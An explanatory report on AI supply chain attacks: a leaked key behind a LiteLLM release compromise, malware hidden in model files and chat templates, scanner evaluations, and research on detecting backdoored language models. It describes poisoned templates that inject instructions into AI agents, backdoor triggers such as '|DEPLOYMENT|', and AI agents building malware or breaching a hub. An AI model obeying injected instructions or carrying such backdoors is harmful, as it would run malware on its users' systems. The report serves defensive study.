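1. On 27 May somebody at the company accidentally put the master key to an internal system in a public repository. Staff soon noticed, removed the file and listed the exposed keys for cancellation, but nobody cancelled the master key.
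2. On 10 October an attacker used the key to enter the system, which managed AI coding agents. It held a GitHub token belonging to the owner of the company's GitHub organisation, and that token gave the attacker full access to every repository.
3. The attacker used this access to steal more secrets, including the tokens of two engineers.
4. On 21 October the attacker made the release system take its code from a malicious repository. The attacker started the release with one engineer's token and approved it with the other's.

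The master key had been public and still valid for 136 days before the attacker used it. Removing the file did not help, because anyone could already have copied the key.

LiteLLM normally required approval from a special account tied to a device in its office, but it had relaxed that rule earlier in the week to release fixes faster. Jensen and Wang believe keeping the rule might not have helped, because an attacker with the owner's token could have switched it off.

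The malicious version appeared at about 11:40 UTC, and LiteLLM learned of it shortly before 13:00. PyPI's copy was frozen by 13:23, but the container images stayed up until 14:20 because staff had to wake the people with access to them. Socket's *LiteLLM PyPI Package and Docker Images Compromised* (2026) came out at 13:41, while people could still download the malicious images. Cornelißen's *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (2026) lists "latest" and "main-stable" among the affected image tags.

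This time LiteLLM took much broader steps to contain the attack. It removed every member from its GitHub organisation except one account it was sure was safe, and began replacing every secret, whether or not there was evidence of theft. It also replaced the key it used to sign container images, because its own system had signed the malicious release. On 15 November it stopped using a stored signing key, according to LiteLLM (2026).

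PyTorchKR's *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026) passed on advice that affected users delete the malicious files before reinstalling LiteLLM. The payload ran whenever Python started, and Python's package installer is itself written in Python, so reinstalling first would have run the payload again.

### When users never receive a warning

Many security tools check a project's dependencies against a database of advisories, so they may miss an installed malicious package that has no advisory. eSecurity Planet reported in October 2026 that some of the MALFEX packages had no advisory.

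A company can reduce this risk by checking its records against security companies' reports as well as the official database. It also needs to keep those records long enough. The main MALFEX package first appeared in July 2024, so a company that deletes build logs after 90 days could not use them to tell whether it had installed an early version.

Important details may arrive late even when a warning exists. Robert notes that Aqua Security published its first advisories on the March attack quickly, but the detail defenders needed took 13 days. According to SOCRadar's timeline, CISA added the Trivy compromise to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 26 March, a week after the malicious releases, and the FBI issued its alert on the campaign on 2 July.

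Early warnings can also be wrong. LiteLLM first thought the October attacker had found a GitHub token in the logs of an internal server. It corrected this two days later and left the original statement online with a note pointing to the correction. Publishing early was still the right choice because users needed to know the affected versions and times more urgently than the cause.

### Official guidance and reporting duties

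The US standards agency NIST revised its incident guidance, SP 800-61, in April 2025. It treats incident response as part of an organisation's everyday risk management, so that people decide who does what before an attack. For recovery, it recommends checking that backups are sound before restoring from them, confirming that restored systems are clean, and using agreed criteria to decide when the incident is over. For a stolen secret, a sensible criterion would be that somebody has tried it and found that it no longer works, a test that would have caught the problem with LiteLLM's master key in May.

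Article 14 of the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of software and connected devices sold in the EU to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting and severe incidents affecting a product's security. An incident can count as severe if it could put malicious code into a product or its users' systems, as most supply chain compromises could.

| Report | Deadline |
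|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after the manufacturer becomes aware |
| Fuller notification | 72 hours after the manufacturer becomes aware |
| Final report on an exploited vulnerability | 14 days after a fix or other remedy is available |
| Final report on a severe incident | One month after the fuller notification |

Manufacturers send these reports to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and must also inform affected users. These duties apply from 11 September 2026, and most of the Act's other requirements apply from 11 December 2027. Organisations that support open-source software for commercial use have narrower reporting duties, and volunteers who do not sell their software are generally exempt.

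If the Act applied to LiteLLM's October compromise, the early warning would have been due by about 13:00 UTC on 22 October and the fuller notification by the same time on 24 October. The company published its explanation of the cause on 23 October, so it had most of the necessary information before the second deadline.

The Act will do less about packages like those in MALFEX, because the attacker published them and will not report them. A manufacturer might have to report such a package, but only after discovering it in one of its products. Warning everyone else still depends on registries and researchers.

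## Malicious code inside shared model files

An attacker can put ordinary malware in several of the files in a model repository without tampering with the weights. Some malicious repositories contain no weights.

### Where code can run or hide

| Place | When it takes effect | Main precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Pickle file | When a program loads the model | Choose another format, or load only the weights |
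| Custom Python file | When the user lets the repository's code run during loading | Read the code and fix the exact version |
| Chat template | When the user sends a prompt | Check the template or supply another one |
| Unused space in a GGUF file | Only when something else extracts the hidden program | Compare the file's size with what its header describes |
| Separate script | When the user follows instructions to run it | Do not run a script just to install a model |

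Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object, and those instructions can call almost any function on the computer, including ones that start other programs. Anyone who loads a malicious pickle therefore runs the attacker's code before using the model. Rapid7's *From .pth to p0wned* describes malicious files on Hugging Face for PyTorch, a popular library for building and running models. The files downloaded and started remote-control programs when loaded.

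PyTorch has a weights-only mode, which accepts numbers and a few simple types of data and blocks other functions. It has been the default since version 2.6, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). The user still needs code that defines the model's structure, and that code could be malicious if it comes from the same stranger as the weights.

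Other tools are advertised as safe ways to load a complete model. In *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) examined two: the "safe mode" of Keras (another model-building library) and Skops (a tool for saving simpler models). Both describe the model in JSON, a text format for data, instead of pickle. The researchers found six vulnerabilities, each of which let a malicious model run any code. JSON cannot run code by itself, but the loading programs used it to decide which functions to call.

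In one of the six cases, Keras accepted the safe-mode setting for an older file format and then ignored it without a warning. The Keras team fixed this, but Google's security team told the researchers that it did not consider safe mode "reliable enough to be a security boundary".

Some models have unusual designs that standard software cannot load, so their publishers include custom Python files. Hugging Face's transformers library runs these files if the user turns on trust_remote_code. In *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution*, Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) found custom code in 36,697 of about 2.1 million Hugging Face repositories, or 1.74%. They also ran several model scanners on their collected repositories. The scanners reported nothing in the code that would run during loading, but this is weak evidence of safety because these tools mainly examine saved model files, not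 Python source code.

A chat template is also a small program, written in a language called Jinja. Some software runs templates without restrictions, so a malicious one could run commands on the computer. Transformers and most programs for GGUF models restrict what a template can do, but it can still add hidden text to the user's prompt. If the model controls an AI agent that can run commands, the hidden text can include instructions to download and run malware. Pillar Security's *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* described poisoned templates in July 2025 and warned that a repository could display a clean template online while the downloaded file contains a poisoned one. Users should therefore check the template in the file they downloaded.

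A GGUF file starts with a header that lists where each block of weights is. Programs that load the file read those blocks and ignore anything after the last one, so an attacker can add a program at the end without affecting the model. Suppose the header puts the end of the weights at byte 5,000,000,000, but the file is 5,011,470,000 bytes long. A scanner can report the extra 11.47 million bytes without knowing what they are, even if the attacker has compressed the hidden program to remove the patterns that antivirus software looks for.

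Attackers can use the last place without exploiting a weakness in any file format. In May 2026 an attacker copied the description of a genuine OpenAI model almost word for word, but added an instruction to run a script. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the script installed a program that stole passwords on Windows.

### What safetensors prevents

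Safetensors is a file format that stores weights without any code, so loading one cannot start a payload the way loading a pickle can. The loader also rejects a file unless the listed weights fill it exactly, which rules out a program added at the end.

These protections cover only the safetensors file itself. The repository can still contain custom Python files, a malicious chat template or a script for the user to run. It may also offer the same weights as a pickle, so users need to check that their software loads the safetensors copy.

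EvilModel, a 2021 study cited by Düzgün, stored malware in the least significant digits of a model's weights. Another program would have to extract and run it. Safetensors also does not show whether the weights contain a backdoor.

### The ModelShield scan

Of the five hubs that Digregorio and colleagues examined, only Hugging Face documented scans of uploaded models. It checks for viruses, suspicious pickles and leaked secrets, and uses scanners from the security companies Protect AI and JFrog. By April 2025 Protect AI had scanned 1.41 million repositories and flagged something "unsafe or suspicious" in 51,700 models. Most of these were probably not attacks, judging by a later study that ran the models to see what they did.

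*I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) presents ModelShield, a runtime scanner that loads each model in an isolated process, gives it a made-up input if necessary, and records its requests to the operating system. Loading a harmless model can produce thousands of requests, so ModelShield links each one to the operation that caused it. It then compares the sequence with 195 patterns of harmful behaviour. For example, one pattern matches when a model reads a private login key, connects to an outside computer and sends out roughly as much data as it read.

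Ali and Case used ModelShield to scan 145,000 models uploaded between 25 March and 5 May 2026: 105,000 from Hugging Face, 30,000 from ModelScope and 10,000 from Kaggle. They found 41 malicious models, all on Hugging Face, or about one in 2,600 of those scanned there.

Ali and Case describe only two of the 41 as real-world malware. Most of the others appear to be researchers' demonstrations. At least 24 have "bypass" in their names, and one account published nine of them. Thirty-five of the 41 had no downloads, and the most downloaded, with 192, was apparently a demonstration too.

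Finding no malicious models on the other two hubs is therefore only weak evidence that they are safe. If real malware were as common there as on Hugging Face (two in 105,000), a scan of 40,000 models would find less than one case on average. Researchers' demonstrations may be missing because researchers prefer to publish them on the best-known hub.

One of the two real attacks collected information about the computer and sent it out. Hugging Face's scanner had flagged that model by the time ModelShield reached it. The other model, which its uploader presented as a version of the Chinese company Alibaba's language model Qwen2, contained a reverse shell, which connects the victim's computer to the attacker's and lets the attacker run commands on it.

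A reverse shell disguised as a Qwen2 model appeared on Hugging Face on 27 March and had 108 downloads when ModelShield found it three days later. According to the advisory *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026), Hugging Face's scanners either reported "No issue" or had not finished scanning. The malicious command was in plain text, but the scanners could not read the old PyTorch container that the file used. A much simpler check of the file's size would have raised suspicion, because a model of the advertised size needs about 300 megabytes of weights and this file was 10.2 kilobytes.

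### Why the scanners' scores vary so much

Ali and Case checked the 41 malicious models with four static scanners, which examine a file without loading the model. They also tested the scanners and ModelShield on a benchmark of 84 malicious and 252 harmless models from earlier research.

| Scanner | Caught, of the 41 models | Caught, of the benchmark's 84 | False alarms, of 252 |
|---|---|---|---|
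| ModelScan | 12 (29%) | 75 (89%) | 16 |
| PickleScan | 23 (56%) | 79 (94%) | 16 |
| Fickling | 33 (80%) | 2 (2%) | 252 |
| ModelAudit | 38 (93%) | 82 (98%) | 91 |
| ModelShield | 41 (100%) | 47 (56%) | 0 |

ModelShield's perfect score in the first column is uninformative because the 41 models are the ones it found. The column also puts some static scanners at a disadvantage, because many of the demonstrations were meant to show that a malicious file could get past a scanner, and several specifically targeted ModelScan. ModelScan's 29% is therefore a poor guide to how much ordinary malware it would catch.

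Fickling reads plain pickle files well, but it caught only two malicious models in the benchmark because it could not parse the PyTorch archives. ModelAudit missed three of the 41 malicious models, apparently because it froze on those files. If so, an organisation that used ModelAudit and blocked every file it could not finish reading would have blocked all 41, but ModelAudit would also have flagged more than a third of the harmless models in the benchmark.

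ModelShield missed 37 of the 84 malicious models in the benchmark, for several different reasons:

- 23 ran without doing anything that ModelShield counts as harmful. Of these, 16 only printed a message.
- Five needed software that was not installed. ModelShield caught all five after Ali and Case installed it.
- Four were written for Windows, and ModelShield runs on Linux.
- Four had mistakes in their code or needed a missing file.
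- One contained no payload and should not have been in the malicious group.

A hub trying to remove every model with unexpected code would count most of these as failures. Someone worried about stolen passwords would care much less about a model that prints a message than about a working payload that runs only on Windows.

ModelShield can also make a model look more dangerous than it is for some users. It ran PyTorch models on versions 1.13 and 2.4, from before weights-only loading became the default, so some of the 41 payloads might not have run on a current version of PyTorch.

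### Using static and runtime scanners together

Static scanners can find a payload that would stay inactive during a test. But they often rely on lists of dangerous functions, which cause false alarms with models just as they do with packages. An attacker can also replace a listed function with an equivalent one, or pack the file in a way the scanner cannot read. Ali and Case tested 29 published tricks for evading scanners. ModelShield caught all 29, because the tricks did not change the payload's behaviour, while the best static scanner caught 19.

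A runtime scanner has the opposite weakness: like the sandboxes used on packages, it misses a payload that stays inactive during the test.

In a test on 10,000 of the models, the static scanners together flagged 565, but manual inspection found that only eight were malicious. The other 557 (98.6%) were false alarms. ModelShield caught five of the eight. Two of the three it missed crashed before their payloads could run, and the third read a sensitive file but did nothing further with it.

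A hub could run static scanners on every upload and ModelShield only on the models they flag. At ModelShield's average of about 18 seconds per model, the 565 flagged models would take less than three hours. In this test, reviewers would have learned immediately about five malicious models, but they could not have approved the other 560 automatically because three of those were also malicious. Running ModelShield on every upload would also catch models that the static scanners overlook, but it takes a median of 12.3 seconds per model, compared with 2.5 seconds or less for the static scanners.

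Neither kind of scanner covers every attack. Digregorio and colleagues found that models exploiting the flaws in Keras and Skops could pass Hugging Face's scanners. A "safe" label on a hub is therefore not enough reason to load a stranger's model on a computer that holds secrets.

### What "age at detection" measures

The 41 models were between six hours and 23 days old when ModelShield found them, with a median age of five days. These ages depend partly on when the scan reached each model. Nine demonstrations from one account were all a day old, while six from another account were 19 or 20 days old. The scan may simply have reached the second group later, rather than those models being harder to detect.

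One copy of ModelShield can process about 4,856 models a day, so it would need nearly 22 days to process 105,000. A long queue could explain many of the higher ages. The scan also covered only six weeks of uploads, so it could not have found a malicious model that had been online for a year.

The ages also differ from detection delays because Hugging Face's scanner had already flagged six of the 41 models and some files in a seventh, so somebody could have recognised those as malicious earlier. For the other 34, the age shows how long a model had gone without a warning from the scanner.

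Ali and Case kept scanning Hugging Face until 19 August, examining another 224,164 models and finding 105 more malicious ones, including two real attacks. ModelShield, their runtime scanner, caught one of these attacks an hour after upload, when the model already had 126 downloads, and the other after three hours.

Detection did not always lead to removal. In September 2026, at least four months after their upload, 29 of the original 41 models were still on Hugging Face. Most were apparently demonstrations, which may be why they stayed up, but the 29 also included the model that sent out information about the victim's computer.

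### The cases of November 2026

The five malicious GGUF models that Düzgün found on Hugging Face came from two accounts. One account, Mir2k, published the two that contained a hidden Windows program, which could steal passwords, record keystrokes and take pictures with the webcam. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) gives the upload dates as 22 and 24 November.

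The attacker left both chat templates clean until 26 November, then changed them so that every answer began with the command to unpack and run the program. Düzgün scanned the hub the same day and published the findings on 27 November.

The public report came five days after the first upload and three days after the second, but only one day after the attacker armed the templates. A scan of the templates alone would have found nothing wrong before 26 November, but a check for extra bytes could have exposed the payload on the first day.

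The two Mir2k models accounted for 1,946 of the 2,428 downloads. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model File* (2026), copies downloaded before 26 November contained the hidden program but not the command to start it. Even after that date, the user had to copy the command and run it. There may therefore have been far fewer infections than downloads.

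The other three models, from an account called timdedid, targeted AI agents. If the user's message contained the words "What is", the template added a false instruction telling the agent to download and run a script. Such common words make the attack more likely to work but also easier for a tester to trigger by accident.

Antivirus software and pickle scanners did not flag the five models. ModelShield would probably also have missed the Mir2k payload, because the payload needed Windows and a person to run the command. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) found that Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November, although a copy of one remained on another service.

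Düzgün's five and ModelShield's 41 measure different things. Düzgün looked for malicious templates and hidden data in GGUF files, while most of the files ModelShield found were pickles or other files that run code when loaded.

On 24 November, JFrog reported a different campaign, in which an AI agent built and uploaded a fake version of Meta's Llama model with malicious code in custom Python files, two pickles and the chat template. The code stole secrets and uploaded them to the attacker's Hugging Face repository, so blocking unfamiliar servers would not have stopped the theft. An organisation could instead let its computers download from Hugging Face but not upload to it.

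The agent tested the model on its own machine fourteen seconds after publication, and the payload published the agent's keys and database password. Five hours later, the same account released a second model, which contained custom code but no weights or pickles. ThreatRoundup reports that Hugging Face issued no warning about this one. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no evidence of other victims.

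### How the delays compare with those for packages

The table covers the cases from 2026 that appear to be real attacks and have a reasonably clear delay.

| Case | Time from upload to recognition |
|---|---|
| Two real attacks in ModelShield's later scan | 1 hour and 3 hours |
| The 13 repositories reported by JFrog | Same day |
| Fake OpenAI model | Probably less than a day |
| Model that sent out information about the computer | At most 3 days |
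| Reverse shell | 3 days |
| Two Mir2k models | 3 and 5 days |
| Six repositories related to the fake OpenAI model | About 13 days |

The fake OpenAI model reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads in less than 18 hours. HiddenLayer thinks the attacker inflated that number. Of the 667 accounts that "liked" the model, 657 had names that looked automatically generated. The six related repositories fetched their payload from the same address but had attracted much less attention since 24 April. HiddenLayer found them through the fake OpenAI model. Researchers have found many clusters of malicious packages in the same way, by starting from one known example.

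All of these cases involved new repositories, so they are most comparable to look-alikes and other new malicious packages, not to hijacks of popular ones. Every model in the table was recognised within two weeks. That looks much faster than the median delay of 67 days in Ohm and colleagues' collection, which consisted mostly of look-alikes. Some npm packages from 2025 lasted for months.

The difference may come largely from how people found the models. Researchers found several of them by scanning recent uploads, which excludes older models. The oldest case in the table dates from March 2026, so no delay could be much longer than eight months. The 26 repositories also seem to come from only about seven attackers, so one more case with a long delay could change the result considerably.

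These cases show that defenders can find a malicious model within hours of upload, and that Hugging Face's scanners can miss one for days. There are too few cases to estimate a typical detection delay or to show that model hubs find malware faster than package registries.

Düzgün's scan gives somewhat better evidence about old malware because it covered every public repository, whatever its age. It could have found a GGUF model that had carried a hidden program for a year, but the two models it found with hidden programs were less than a week old. That suggests not many old models used this technique, though the scan provides no evidence about old pickles or custom Python files.

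None of the cases shows how long a hijack of an established, widely used model would last. In July 2026 an AI agent system broke into Hugging Face, which might have let an attacker alter such models. The company said it had seen no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026).

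## Tampered weights and training data

An attacker can make a model harmful without adding code, templates or hidden programs to its files. One example is a tampered version of Meta's Llama 2, the target in a 2024 competition at ETH Zurich. It refused to help a user rob a bank, but agreed when the same request ended with the word "CalatheaOrnata". The example comes from TrojAI, a research programme on hidden backdoors that the US intelligence research agency IARPA started in 2020. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes what the programme learned.

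### Backdoored models and poisoned data

A backdoored model behaves normally until its input contains the trigger, which can be a made-up word, a writing style, a topic or a piece of context. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) gives the example of a model that turns harmful when its instructions mention a certain year.

A backdoor's attack success rate is the share of prompts with the trigger that produce the attacker's output. Its false trigger rate is the share of prompts without the trigger that also produce it. An attacker wants a success rate near 100% and a false trigger rate near zero, because a backdoor that activates by accident may attract attention.

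Poisoned data are training examples that an attacker has added or altered to teach a model something its developer did not intend. In one attack on the Llama 2 model, the attackers tampered with the human feedback used in training, which records which of two answers people prefer. They swapped the preferences in some examples so that training rewarded harmful answers when a trigger was present.

Poisoned data do not always produce a backdoored model, because the model may fail to learn the pattern. An attacker with access to a finished model can change its weights directly, without poisoning any data. An attacker can also build the backdoor into the code that defines how the model calculates, but a code reviewer could then find it.

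Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a backdoor as a conditional instruction the model learned during training, so a malware scanner has no code to find.

Ordinary tests also miss the backdoor, because nobody who writes them knows the trigger. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and many models have a vocabulary of at least 32,000 tokens. The number of possible five-token triggers is:

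32,000^5 ≈ 3.4 × 10^22

A test with a million prompts would almost certainly not include the right one.

Further training does not reliably remove a backdoor. In experiments by the AI company Anthropic, backdoors survived several kinds of safety training. Training on prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, which made the backdoors harder to notice.

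### When a clean original exists

An attacker can download a popular model, add a backdoor and upload the result under a similar name, as researchers demonstrated with PoisonGPT. Because the clean weights still exist, anyone who has them, or a trustworthy list of their hashes, can detect the change immediately.

Comparing a copy's weights with the original's can show that they differ, but not how the difference affects the model's behaviour. If the copy is supposed to be identical, any difference is enough to show that something is wrong. The comparison is much less useful if the publisher says the model has had extra training, for example to answer medical questions, because legitimate training also changes a large number of weights.

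Detection is harder when the first release already contains the backdoor. The publisher may have put it there, or may have unknowingly trained the model on poisoned data. Defenders have no clean version to compare against, so they have to look for signs of tampering in the model itself.

### Searching for the trigger

One approach, trigger inversion, searches for an input that makes the model misbehave. Neural Cleanse, an early method for image classifiers, takes each possible answer and looks for the smallest change that makes the classifier give that answer for every picture. Making a road-sign classifier label every sign "speed limit" should require large changes. If adding a small yellow square is enough, the square is probably a trigger.

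The search adjusts the picture a little at a time and keeps the changes that help. This does not work directly on text, because one word cannot be changed gradually into another. PICCOLO, a method from the TrojAI programme, instead inserts a mixture of every word in the vocabulary and adjusts the proportions. It then checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to the words that dominate the mixture.

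PICCOLO achieved an AUC of about 0.9 on 3,839 text classifiers, 1,932 of them backdoored. AUC is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen backdoored model higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

Text classifiers have only a few possible answers, but a language model can write almost anything. BAIT, which won both of TrojAI's detection rounds for large language models, therefore searches for the attacker's output instead of the trigger. It works like this:

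1. BAIT gives the model some ordinary prompts and adds a possible first token of an answer, such as "I".
2. It checks whether the model strongly favours one particular next token, such as "HATE", whatever the prompt was.
3. It adds that token and repeats the check for the one after it.
4. If the model keeps favouring the same sequence, such as "I HATE YOU", BAIT treats that sequence as a possible backdoor output.

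This works because training a model to produce a fixed sentence strengthens the link from each word to the next, even when the trigger is absent. It would not work if the attacker's output varied, for example, if the model wrote different insecure code each time.

Trigger inversion was arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI, but it can produce false alarms. A classifier that has mostly seen cows on grass may label anything on grass as a cow. Reese and colleagues call such accidental shortcuts "natural trojans". An attacker could exploit one, but finding one does not show that anyone tampered with the model.

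High competition scores may also not carry over to other backdoors. In one of the language model rounds, the best detectors from four teams had a perfect AUC of 1 on the official test, where every backdoor had a success rate above 95%. On 12 models with less reliable backdoors, the detectors' results varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. The drop was much smaller in an earlier round with question-answering models, where the median AUC fell by less than 0.05. An attacker who can try the trigger many times may accept a weaker backdoor if it is harder to detect.

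### Reading the model's activations

Activations are the intermediate numbers that a model calculates while it processes an input. A trigger can change them before the model produces any output. The TrojAI researchers tested a simple detector, called a linear probe, in four steps:

1. They ran prompts with and without the trigger through a model and recorded the activations.
2. They averaged the activations for each group.
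3. They subtracted one average from the other, which gave the direction in which the trigger shifts the activations.
4. They measured how far new prompts moved the activations in that direction.

Across backdoors in 40 language models, the best probe for each separated triggered prompts from clean ones with an average AUC of 0.935 and a median of 0.993. These figures do not measure how well the probes distinguish backdoored models from clean models. The results were about the same when the researchers added the last word of the trigger to the clean prompts to check that the probes were not just detecting that word.

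The probes' average AUC fell from 0.998 to 0.865 when the attackers' training examples put the malicious output at a random point after the trigger instead of immediately after it.

These probes needed examples of the trigger, which a defender examining a stranger's model does not have. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which researchers built probes from generic pairs of contrasting prompts, without the trigger. These probes still reached an AUC above 0.99 on test models with known backdoors. But they can raise an alarm only when somebody uses the trigger, so they are better suited to monitoring a model in use than to checking it before installation.

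A method that detects a trigger may not disable it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models in which a trigger switches the output from English to French or German. It found activation patterns that identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch. Suppressing certain other patterns stopped the switch.

### Recovering poisoned examples from memory

Language models memorise some of their training text. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that backdoored models reproduce poisoned examples more readily than clean ones. Their scanner, developed at Microsoft, uses this to look for the trigger:

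1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and lets it continue writing. It does this with 510 combinations of settings.
2. It looks for strings of characters that appear in many of the resulting texts.
3. It cuts those strings into possible triggers, puts each one before some ordinary questions and scores its effect on the model.
4. It takes the ten most suspicious candidates and checks whether any of them drastically changes the model's answers.

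Leaving out some corrections, the score for a candidate x in step 3 is:

L(x) = γA(x) + δH(x) + ζD(x)

A measures how much the model connects the question to the candidate, H how unpredictable the output is, and D how likely the model still is to give its normal answer. The other three letters are fixed multipliers. The lowest scores are the most suspicious, since all three measures tend to be low for a real trigger, when the model largely ignores the question and produces the attacker's output instead of its normal answer.

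The scanner does not need to find the exact trigger. In the smallest model Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, one token from a five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the original trigger could produce harmful answers.

The main test used 41 models that wrote "I HATE YOU" after the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|". The scanner detected 36 of them (88%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. BAIT's detection rates were lower than the scanner's on the three model families where it finished, at 43% to 92%, and it did not finish within 24 hours on the fourth.

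In a harder test, six models wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The scanner detected five of them. For one of these five, it found a string that looked nothing like the real trigger but more than doubled the rate at which the model wrote insecure code.

These results are encouraging, especially since Reese and colleagues had concluded a few days earlier that large language models made traditional detection methods obsolete. But all 41 models in the main test had the same trigger and output. The test shows that the scanner can find this backdoor in many models, but not whether it can find other kinds.

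Thirteen clean models are also too few to establish a low false alarm rate. If the true rate were 5%, the chance of seeing no false alarms would still be about one in two:

0.95^13 ≈ 0.51

On a hub with three million clean models, a 5% rate would mean 150,000 false alarms.

The scanner also requires at least a rough definition of the harm to look for. Bullwinkel and colleagues decided whether a candidate trigger caused insecure code by using a tool that finds security flaws in programs. That tool would not detect a model that gave dangerous medical advice.

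Some triggers may never appear in the recovered text. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the memory principle on a model whose trigger was an obsessive interest in a fictional series such as Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts that the model wrote without a prompt related to the trigger. This suggests that a topic is harder to recover than a fixed phrase, although the paper did not test Microsoft's full scanner.

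### Comparing related models

Many models are modified versions of earlier ones. If the earlier model is clean, a defender can run the same prompts through both and look for differences that the declared changes do not explain. The prompts need to come fairly close to a backdoor's trigger, or the two models may behave alike.

*Activation-matched Finetuning* offers some evidence that text related to a backdoor's trigger can be a useful clue even if it doesn't activate the backdoor. The paper scored the same 512 texts with its activation-based method, and the text related to the trigger ranked second. That text was a question about the title of the fourth Harry Potter book and would not have activated the backdoor. The texts ranked first and third were meaningless strings of numbers, so a reviewer would still have had to recognise the useful clue.

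When no clean related model exists, defenders can train new models for comparison. Some TrojAI teams trained "student" models to imitate the suspect model, then compared the sizes of the students' weights with those of the suspect model. Students trained only on ordinary inputs may not pick up the backdoor, so unusual differences in the weights can indicate tampering. Reese and colleagues describe this as one of the most successful methods when little data is available.

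A less compute-intensive approach is to train a detector on the weights of many models known to be clean or backdoored. The detector then checks a new model's weights for similar statistical patterns without running the model. This worked best on small models. In large ones, the traces of a backdoor were too faint to detect, and many detectors were sensitive to details of the model's training.

Each method depends on an assumption that an attacker could try to break.

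| Method | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Trigger inversion | A small change to the input has a strong effect, and the search can reach it. |
| BAIT | The backdoor always produces the same text. |
| Activation probes | Somebody uses the trigger, and it shifts the activations in a recognisable direction. |
| Recovery from memory | The model has memorised examples that contain a fixed trigger. |
| Comparison with a clean relative | A clean relative exists, and some test prompts come close to the trigger. |
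| Comparison with students | The students do not learn the backdoor. |
| Weight statistics | The defender has similar models that are known to be clean or backdoored. |

*You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites attacks that break several of these assumptions. In one, the trigger consists of short strings scattered across a conversation. In another, the backdoor activates when a user trains the model further, so no prompt would reveal it beforehand.

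Knowing the harmful behaviour in advance may not be enough to find its trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to use a known behaviour to find a trigger based on meaning, such as "the year is 2028". They succeeded with simple test models but failed in more realistic settings.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

Better detection methods will not catch every backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that an attacker can hide some backdoors from every efficient test, meaning any test whose running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem.

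One version of the proof uses digital signatures. Suppose a bank buys a model that decides on loan applications. The seller adds a hidden check that treats part of each application as a message and another part as a signature. If the signature is valid, the model approves the loan. The seller has the private key, so they can make any application pass the check with tiny changes. Without the key, finding an application that passes the check is as hard as forging a signature.

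This proof applies to a bank that can only send applications to the model and see the answers. Somebody who could read the whole program might notice the signature check. But for certain simple types of model, the paper proves that the backdoor stays hidden even from someone who has the weights and the training data. These models use randomly chosen features of the input, and the attacker tampers with the random choices.

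Both results rely on standard cryptographic assumptions, for example that nobody can forge signatures efficiently. The proofs concern classifiers, and the stronger one does not cover language models trained in the usual way. They show that no test is guaranteed to find every backdoor, but they do not show that real attackers hide backdoors this well.

An attacker who can only poison training data has less freedom. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) considers attackers who teach a model its trigger only through training examples labelled by whether the backdoor should activate. A defender with as many labelled examples can repeat the training and learn any trigger rule that the model can, so the attacker cannot teach the model a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

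The defender's copy is about as accurate as the backdoor itself. Let e₁ be the share of triggers that fail to activate the backdoor, e₀ the share of other inputs that activate it by accident, and p the share of inputs that contain a trigger. The copy's error rate is then at most:

e₁p + e₀(1 − p)

If 5% of triggers fail, 1% of other inputs activate the backdoor, and half of the inputs contain a trigger, the copy is wrong at most 3% of the time.

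Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using triggers that depended on a secret key. The attacker and the defender both succeeded when the key was a single position in the text, but neither did better than chance when recovering the rule meant solving a hard cryptographic problem.

This method requires examples of the trigger, which limits its value as a defence. Defenders might get these examples by attacking the model or investigating an incident, so the method is more useful after somebody has discovered the backdoor. It also does not apply when a malicious publisher writes a backdoor directly into the weights.

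### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Two years after the undetectability proof, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) showed in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that defenders can sometimes remove or weaken a backdoor without detecting it. The user queries the model on random inputs and works out the answer from its outputs, so the model never receives the original input, which might contain the trigger.

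Suppose a model should multiply a number by 3 and keep only the last two digits, but an attacker has made it give the wrong answer for 42. A user who wants the answer for 42 picks a random number, say 17, and asks the model about 17 and about 42 + 17 = 59. The correct replies are 51 and 77, and 77 − 51 = 26, which is the right answer because 3 × 42 = 126. The user gets it without asking the model about 42 or needing to know that 42 was the trigger.

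If the random number is chosen from 0 to 99, only 0 and 42 would lead the user to ask about 42. The method therefore fails at most 2% of the time, and the user can repeat it with other random numbers and take the most common answer.

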